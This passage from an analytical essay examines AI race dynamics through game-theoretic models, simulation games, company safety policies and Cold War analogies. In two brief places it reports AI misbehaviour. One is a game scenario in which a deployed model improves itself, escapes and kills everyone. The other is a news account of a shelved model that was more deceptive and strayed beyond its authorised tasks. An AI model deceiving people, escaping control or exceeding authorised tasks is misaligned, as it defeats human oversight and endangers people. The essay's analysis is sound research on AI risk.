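| Five teams, enmity 1, $\mu = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest in the first column, where teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. The first column may have described AI research fairly well in 2013, but companies that test their models every week are closer to the other two. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

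This model accounts for the size of the disaster through enmity, which is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In the invented race, enmity is 100/200, or 0.5, when D is 100. If D rises to 300, enmity falls to 0.25 and the teams choose more safety. A worse disaster makes these teams more careful, as common sense suggests.

### Can a disaster be too big to matter?

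RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the choice to a comparison of two quantities. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI first, which gives it $A$ and the other country $B$. If both accelerate or both are careful, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country whose rival accelerates has a smaller chance, $x$. If either country accelerates, both lose $c$, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. The value of $c$ is an average, so a 10 percent chance of losing 400 points counts as 40.

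Suppose that the rival is careful. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from one half to $1 - x$, but it also brings the cost $c$ on both countries. It is better off accelerating only if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

If the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and $x = 0.1$, the left side is 40. If $c$ is less than 40, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 40, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what the other does. Neither then has a reason to change if both are careful. But neither has a reason to change if both are accelerating, however large $c$ is, because a country whose rival is accelerating loses $c$ whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its chance of winning.

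The RAND researchers also let the countries choose again and again, with a probability $p$ that AGI fails to arrive in any given round. Meanwhile both earn something from lesser AI. If each country keeps to one policy, mutual caution is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < g$$

where $g$ is how much more a country earns per round if both are careful than it would by accelerating alone. With $c = 20$ and the other numbers as before, the bracket comes to 20. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, $g$ has to be more than 20. If the chance is only one in ten, $g$ has to be more than about 2.2.

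Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. This holds only if caution is more rewarding than accelerating in the meantime, and it may well be less rewarding, since a country that accelerates probably gets useful products sooner. If $g$ is −5, caution requires $c$ to be above 45 when AGI has an even chance of arriving each round and above 85 when the chance is one in ten, so the delay makes cooperation harder. Countries can make cooperation easier by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. When AGI is far off, this threat can work as long as two cautious countries do better each round than two accelerating ones and each can tell when the other has cheated.

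Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also found that the length of a race affects whether players develop safely. The players in their model copy whichever strategies do well, instead of working out the best one. If the final prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk of a setback is very high. When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, players would be better off if they were all safe once that risk exceeds 33 percent, but safe behaviour spreads only above 78 percent. In a long race, where the earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, safe players usually do better.

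David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a bleaker conclusion, which is that the size of the disaster may have no effect on the race at all. He considers two states that are each able to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AGI does what its makers want and is worth $V$, of which the other state gets a share $S$. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state $D$. The state that deploys first can expect

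$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and the state that follows can expect

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A state would rather lead than follow when $L$ is greater than $F$. The term with $D$ is the same in both, so it drops out, and what is left is

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the loser, and has an 80 percent chance of working. Deploying it subtracts 10 from the leader's payoff, and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 from each state's. The leader can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower can expect −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather be the leader than the follower.

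With these numbers, a state prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two the suicide region. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 2,000 widens the region, because the upper limit rises to 512.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5. According to a plain-language version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, nobody would normally build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but states may do so if the prize is the world and the explosion would hit them even if a rival built it.

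Under nuclear deterrence, both states survive if neither attacks, so a state considering a first strike has to weigh the full damage from retaliation against no damage from waiting. The worse nuclear war would be, the more a state would need to gain from an attack to justify it. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting does not protect a state from its rival's AGI.

The cancellation also depends on both states being equally likely to get AGI right. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, $D$ becomes a reason to hurry. In the example, if the state gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's only 70 percent, its expected loss from following is now 300. It would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, because that would prevent a more dangerous launch. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies,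 such as Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. Both states can believe that their own AGI would be safer, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

### Why RAND and Tan disagree

Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. In his view, the RAND model describes countries that can still choose whether to start racing, whereas in his own model the rival is already racing. This is mostly right, and the two models are mathematically compatible. In the RAND model, too, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out once the rival accelerates.

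Fear of disaster gives a state a reason to be careful only if its restraint makes disaster less likely. Suppose we change one number in the invented race, so that the chance of disaster is 15 percent whether one state rushes or both do. A state with a rushing rival can now expect 0.85 × 50 − 0.15D if it rushes and 0.85 × 10 − 0.15D if it is careful. Rushing is better by 34 points whatever D is, so the state would rush even if disaster meant extinction. In the original version, its restraint lowered the danger from 25 to 15 percent, so a D above 290 made it careful even though its rival was rushing.

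Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race in which the rival has a finished system and will certainly release it, but it fits less well earlier on. A state that slows down may take some pressure off its rival, which can then spend longer on safety. Two reckless projects may also be more dangerous than one. If each had an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28 percent, and one state could nearly halve that risk by being careful. But if all the danger comes from whichever superintelligence is first, the second project may add very little risk. Nobody has good evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

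Tan also leaves out the possibility that both states wait. He compares leading with following a rival that has already deployed. A state that expected its rival to hold back would compare deploying now with waiting, and in the example it would lose 130 by deploying and nothing by waiting. It might even gain by waiting, because Tan assumes that the chance of safe AGI grows with research time.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two companies, each of which can stop at any time. They suggest the model may also apply to states. The danger depends on the most advanced technology either company has built, and it ends when both have stopped. If the danger gets high enough and each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race eventually ends. Beyond a certain point, each would want to stop even if its rival's technology stood still, so a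 company that stops then knows its rival will see this and stop too.

In one version of the model, the latest date at which the race ends is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\beta + \gamma/2}{\lambda_0}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the initial danger and $\kappa$ is how fast it grows. $\beta$ is how fast the prize grows with better technology, and $\gamma$ is how much a company's share of it depends on being ahead. With $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 1$, $\kappa = 0.4$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.2$, the race lasts at most about 3.5 units of time. Doubling the initial danger shortens that limit to about 1.7, while doubling how strongly the share depends on being ahead lengthens it to about 4.7.

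The result changes if companies are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. A company that stops will then fall behind for a while without ending the danger, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster is certain. Distrust can also make both sides race to ruin, if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, even when neither is. So Fudenberg and Koh can get Tan's result, but only when a state has little hope that stopping will make its rival stop too.

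Some evidence suggests that the people who build AI see their problem this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such a deal would be hard to enforce. Favouring a pause that nobody expects to happen is easy, so these answers don't prove that either company would stop.

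### When would a state want a moratorium?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to serve a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. In their model, each state either pauses or races. A win by a racing state carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state carries none. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat $1 - W$, and both sides lose $C$ in a catastrophe.

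For two equally capable states, pausing is the better answer to a rival that pauses when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{2(1-s)}\left(1 - e^{-B}\right) - 1$$

and the better answer to a rival that races when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{2(1-s)}\left(e^{B} - 1\right) - 1$$

In these formulas $e$ is the usual mathematical constant, $s$ is the safety of a racing state, 0.85, and $B$ is the boost from racing, equal to $(1-s)/\sigma$. The last quantity, $\sigma$, is uncertainty. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the formulas, so it really measures how far luck decides the winner. The formulas give these minimum values of $C$:

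| A state prefers to pause if | Winner takes all, little luck ($W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$) | Smaller prize, little luck ($W=0.7$, $\sigma=0.1$) | Winner takes all, more luck ($W=1$, $\sigma=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Its rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

In the first column, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, a situation the paper calls Preemption. If a catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. Between those values, each state wants to do what the other does, as in the RAND coordination game. The paper calls this Trust.

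The large gap between 1.6 and 8.9 again comes from how much one state can reduce the danger. If its rival pauses, a state that also pauses avoids the risk of about 12 percent that it would create by racing alone. If its rival races, pausing lowers the risk only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win. The harm from a catastrophe still affects the decision, but it has to be much larger to change it.

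The model has a fourth situation, Subversion, for states that are not equally capable. Suppose that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If $C$ is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to spoil its victory. The follower races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. This is an awkward possibility for the United States, which is ahead. A comfortable lead makes it easier to be careful, but China may respond to that caution by taking more risks.

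Whether 8.9 is a high threshold depends on what a loss of control would mean. The threshold is probably low for a leader who thinks a loss of control would kill everyone, and such a leader ought to pause alone. Neither government does so, which suggests that they think catastrophe less likely or less terrible than this, or that they don't reason this way. Roussel and colleagues took their 15 percent from surveys in which expert opinion varied widely. They also argue that governments are becoming more worried, and point to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But a government gives up little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of how much it would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

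The assumption that a pausing state can win without risk is also generous. A pause in this model is a slower, perfectly safe way to build superintelligence, since somebody still gets the prize. If a moratorium meant that nobody got it, or if some danger remained afterwards, pausing would be less attractive than it appears in the table.

### Changing the payoffs

If the size of the disaster cancels out, telling leaders that it would be even worse won't help. Tan therefore wants to change what the winner and loser get. His first remedy is liability: a developer would have to deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the state that deploys faces this cost, so the cost doesn't cancel out.

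Tan calculates that the liability should be $2D$, because each of the two states would lose $D$ in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the liability is 2,000, and a state would deploy only if AGI was worth at least 512.5. Deployment starts to benefit the two states combined at the same value. Tan admits nobody could put up twice the losses from global ruin, and thinks the rule suits smaller disasters better. A smaller sum would still discourage some reckless deployments.

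The figure of $2D$ doesn't quite match the proposal, however. In Tan's formula, the liability is due only if the AGI goes wrong, whereas his custodian would keep the money after any uncertified launch. Because the custodian's penalty is certain, it can be smaller. In the example, 400 would be enough, which is 2,000 multiplied by the 20 percent chance of failure. This makes the remedy more practical for companies, but not for states, because no authority could take a deposit from the United States or China and refuse to return it.

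The other remedy is to share the prize. The loser's share has to be at least

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

to close the suicide region. In the example this is 200/410, or about 49 percent. If $D$ is large, the required share is always close to half, since the winner must have almost nothing to gain from being first. The invented race at the start requires less, because each state's restraint makes disaster less likely there. With a split of 60 to 40, a D of just over 18 is enough to make both states careful.

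Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise to give away much of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. Sharing lowers the effective enmity between companies because it makes losing less bad. If the winner gives away half the prize to causes that every company values as much as its own profits, enmity is halved. For two bitter enemies who know each other's capabilities, with $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 percent. The promise helps less if the companies care less about the causes. It would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so that no company would wait for others to sign first.

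Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from joining an agreement to share the prize, especially when the competition is most dangerous. But the companies in their model are subject to the same legal system, and even they might not keep the promise. A company that gained enough power from AI could obstruct the courts meant to enforce it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could resist enforcement even more easily. A promise to share the prize is therefore least believable when the winner would take everything, which is also when it is most needed.

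Tan recommends combining liability with sharing the prize. Liability alone might fail because a state that expects total dominance may be willing to forfeit its deposit to get it. Sharing the prize makes that less tempting.

### Would a small disaster change anything?

Tan expects a limited accident to do little by itself to make governments cooperate, although many people hope it would frighten them into doing so, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety. His examples include a trading program that crashes the markets and an AI that cuts the power to hospitals to balance the grid. Such an accident might convince leaders that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this only raises $D$, which cancels out. If each state also thinks itself the more responsible one, the accident gives it another reason to build AGI first.

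An accident could raise $D$, but it might also convince leaders that AGI is less likely to work. In Tan's formula, this makes deployment less attractive, because a state doesn't get the prize if deployment ends in disaster. The effect is small in the example, where AGI is worth 100. If the chance of success fell from 80 to 40 percent, the value above which leading is better than following would rise from 12.5 to 25.

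The RAND model gives more reason for hope. If both countries saw the accident and concluded that $c$ was more than the gain from racing, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would still have to believe that the other had reached the same conclusion, and a widely seen accident could help with that. Tan himself thinks a severe enough accident could work if it led governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing.

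### What the models can't show about real states

None of these models estimates how dangerous the real race is, and their conclusions depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose two analysts use the RAND model with a prize of 100 for the winner, nothing for the loser, and $c$ set at 25. One thinks a careful country still has a 40 percent chance of beating a reckless one, so the gain from racing is 10 and mutual caution is stable. The other thinks the chance is 10 percent, so the gain is 40 and the country should race whatever its rival does.

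The models also treat each country as one person who chooses how fast to go, although companies make most of these choices. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so a policy that is good for the country over decades may be bad for the party in power. The two countries may also want different things, but the RAND model gives them the same payoffs and view of the risks. Limiting the choice to careful or reckless leaves out a great deal, including attempts to sabotage or attack a rival.

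Even the trade-off between speed and safety may be weaker than the models assume. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that countries may face this trade-off, particularly if they think others are not taking similar precautions. The RAND researchers add that a country that rushes could have accidents that turn its public against AI, and so end up slower than a careful rival.

Finally, real people may not make these calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a race, choosing safe or unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. Each unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but also raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

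Players took unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60. Tan's cancellation can't explain this, because each player faced a separate risk. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These last two patterns need confirmation, because the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had found nothing. Volunteers playing a short game are also weak evidence of how a government would act. Still, a leader who behaved like these players would pay more attention to what the rival had just done than to how large the danger was.

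## Do leaders take more risks when they believe the winner takes all?

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, pairs of volunteers raced for a prize of 100 points. A single round earned at most 2.4 points, so the race was close to winner-takes-all. Because every pair raced for the same prize, the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful with less at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han also review contest experiments that compared different prizes. In these, people often took bigger risks when more of the reward went to the winner, or when they were unlikely to win. This is probably the most direct evidence that winner-takes-all changes behaviour, because the experimenters controlled the prize. But the results depended on the details of the contest, and governments may behave differently from volunteers playing for small sums.

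### Simulated races

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that their team ran six times. In a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, the players had to recommend what the US president should do. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted direct help from the government.

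Girven, a member of the RAND team, says that each exercise in the series lasts two hours and that the players have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The team had by then held 52 exercises with nine different scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That comes to about 13 people per exercise, so perhaps 80 people played Two Moonshots.

Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing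 to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

This fits the idea that winner-takes-all thinking makes leaders take risks, but the players already held their beliefs before the exercise. Someone who distrusts China may expect a large first-mover advantage and also favour tough measures, without either view causing the other. RAND could test whether the belief causes the risk-taking by telling half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would soon fade. Bypassing normal procedures also doesn't show that a government would accept a catastrophe. A government that thinks it has 12 months may skip a slow review only because it has no time, though this removes a chance for somebody to object.

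Players behaved much more recklessly in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and usually has two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides up its research effort. It doesn't know what the other teams are choosing, and it can keep its own choices secret afterwards. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

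No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because in at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players who represented companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves until close to the end.

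The teams that were losing also took risks. In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in few games, and even then at least one team with large research resources usually cheated. The facilitators think the side in second place feels justified in attacking because it expects to lose its independence once the leader deploys. Yet the race often had no single winner because several teams finished on the last turn, and one unsafe system was enough to ruin the ending for everybody.

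Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many races ended badly, but they say that humanity's survival depended on dice rolls in virtually all of the races they describe. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* follows one game in Paris, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. With human-level AI within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone.

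We can learn little from the ending of that game about how a real race would end, because the designers built into the rules their view that powerful AI will come soon and is likely to be dangerous. They also ran the game and wrote up what they remembered, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

The players' choices are more interesting than the endings, but no control group played a version in which AGI was worth less or finishing second was tolerable. The prize may have made players reckless, but they may also have been curious to see what would happen late in a long game, when extinction had no real consequences for them. Players in some games did agree to pause before anyone had AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators concede that such caution may be less realistic. Still, these pauses suggest that players find it easier to hold back before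 the prize is within reach.

### What officials have said

Real officials have also planned for the race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a series of planning exercises in which officials tried to predict how the United States and China would respond to each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan won't say how the exercises ended. He grew more worried that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and he argues that winning without safety would be pointless.

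His successors drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In early 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, warned that China would win if the United States burdened itself with unnecessary regulations. Vice President J.D. Vance said that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Companies encouraged this view. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was shrinking and urged it to cut regulations.

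A government can risk disaster without believing that it is doing so, and this may be true of these officials. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House until August 2025, said that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely. If they also thought loss of control was unlikely, they weren't knowingly gambling with it, as the states in the theoretical models do. An intelligence explosion is also what makes winner-takes-all most plausible, so doubting it gave them less reason to think the winner would take all. They wanted to beat China anyway, and many of them disliked regulation for other reasons.

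Who governs may matter as much as the size of the prize. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, told Axios that the race in the game is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Players' prejudices about each party may explain some of this, but the contrast between Sullivan and Sacks also suggests that who governs matters.

### What companies have done

Rendall and colleagues fear that belief in a decisive advantage could lead even responsible people to cut corners, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. The record of AI companies partly supports the first fear. Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, describes outside tests that lasted only days or weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that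 OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Brundage also points to lapses in security. Hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and US prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. As of May 2025, Anthropic had only recently claimed it could keep out sophisticated non-state attackers.

These facts show that companies cut corners, but they are only moderate evidence of why. Any company with impatient customers and close competitors has a reason to release products early, even if it expects the market to have many winners. Some of the recklessness may also come from the kind of people who join the race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If careless developers are faster, they could take the lead without anyone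 having changed their mind about risk.

The companies' safety policies are more revealing, because in them the companies state how a competitor's behaviour would affect their own. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective.

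These conditions are fairly strict and would rule out quietly skipping a test, but they would still let the least careful serious competitor lower the standard for everyone else. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the competitor has already made the world dangerous, because one more risky system then adds relatively little risk, much as in Tan's model of states.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was changing its safety controls. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves. The clause on competitors therefore stood at least until May, but the overhaul may have changed it since.

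Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it replaced the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. But one of its executives, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

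This is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety commitment and citing its competitors as a reason. It doesn't show that the company expected the winner to take everything, because the executive's argument works just as well if Anthropic merely thought that pausing alone would achieve nothing. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still addresses competitors, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

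Companies also hold back sometimes. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In August OpenAI had also halted its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and eWeek reported that the company wouldn't say when the run would restart. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

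OpenAI shelved a finished model despite being in a very close race, which no team in Intelligence Rising did. This is good evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety, because shelving a model costs money and gives competitors an opening. But OpenAI's loss was modest. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and caution was partly in its commercial interest, because customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that would put its maker far ahead, but that researchers couldn't show to be safe. Several company leaders have since called for a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that they don't expect their companies to hold back such a model if their competitors don't also slow down.

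### The race against a German bomb

The United States began its atomic project to get a bomb before Germany, which turned out to be barely pursuing one. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Their fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the best physicists in the world and a German bomb could have decided the war.

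The fear led to at least one major shortcut. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, let Fermi build it under the stands of a stadium in the middle of the city instead. Compton didn't ask the university's president, because he thought the president would have to refuse. The reactor worked safely that December. By then the German army had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and had given up direct control of the research.

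The Americans didn't learn this for another two years. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the United States wouldn't have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. The project continued and tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

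Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos once he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. In a 1985 essay, he remembered asking his colleagues why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others wanted to save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few worried about their careers. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

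A mistaken belief about a rival helped to start this project, but correcting the belief didn't stop it, because the project had acquired other purposes. Some of these predated the discovery in Strasbourg. In May 1943 the committee in charge had already discussed the Japanese fleet as the best first target. The United States was still at war, so continuing wasn't obviously irrational. The case is therefore strong evidence that a race can continue after its original justification has gone. It is weaker evidence that belief in a decisive advantage makes people reckless, and Compton's decision is a better example of that.

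### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviets had tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies thought he might have as many as 500 within a few years. With that many, a surprise attack might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, giving the Soviet Union something like a decisive strategic advantage.

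President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American spy planes had found little sign of a large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and he didn't want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. Satellite photographs then settled the question. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for these missiles, when it probably had about four.

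Fear of a surprise attack had meanwhile led the air force to keep some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, so that they would survive if Soviet missiles destroyed the rest without warning. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of the bombs went through several of the steps needed to detonate. The United States was risking an accidental nuclear explosion to protect itself from a missile force that hardly existed.

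Again, learning the truth did not stop the build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false belief in a Soviet lead had helped to put the United States far ahead, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to gamble. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

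Some people also benefited from the mistake. The air force, which wanted more missiles, gave much higher estimates of Soviet strength than the army and navy did. Christopher Preble argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) that the gap gave Kennedy a way to attack Eisenhower's limits on spending. People can sincerely believe an estimate that suits them when the evidence is thin, so not everyone was necessarily lying. It is fair to suspect the same bias in a company that wants less regulation and warns that China is catching up.

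Both stories are famous partly because the fears were wrong, so we can't use them to judge how often such fears are wrong. The United States has also underestimated a rival. In 1949 its intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would probably get an atomic bomb in 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. A government that had learned only from the missile gap would have dismissed a true warning.

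## Could the race cause a war before anyone has AGI?

A state that thinks it is losing the race can attack the leader's AI programme instead of speeding up its own. Countries have attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear programmes in this way. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in the early 1960s the Kennedy administration discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb. Such an attack is preventive, because the target doesn't have the weapon yet.

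A leader who considers a preventive attack usually believes that the rival will soon be permanently stronger. The leader must also think there is too little time to catch up, steal the technology, negotiate, or wait to see whether the fear was justified. An attack can then look better than waiting even if it will probably go badly, because the leader is comparing it with the expected defeat rather than with today's peace. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, who later co-wrote the AGI Rideout strategy, gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a desperate state that started a disastrous war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

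Suppose that a state would lose 100 points if its rival came to dominate it. An attack would cut the chance of this by two-thirds, but the state would lose 30 points on average from the attack itself, mostly through retaliation. If the state puts the chance of domination at 60 percent, it expects to lose 60 points by waiting and 50 by attacking, so it attacks. If it puts the chance at 30 percent, it expects to lose 30 by waiting and 40 by attacking, so it waits. The expected losses are equal at 45 percent.

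This calculation depends only on the state's own estimate of the chance. If Fearon is right that AGI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, the true chance may be close to zero, but a leader who thinks it is 60 percent will attack anyway. Mueller therefore argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts do. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead.

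For a war to start, a state must want to attack and deterrence must fail. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, researchers or the AI models themselves, with methods ranging from missiles to hacking and assassination. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, since everyone can see how much damage they would do. Smaller or more secret attacks are harder to deter, and one of them could grow into a war that nobody planned.

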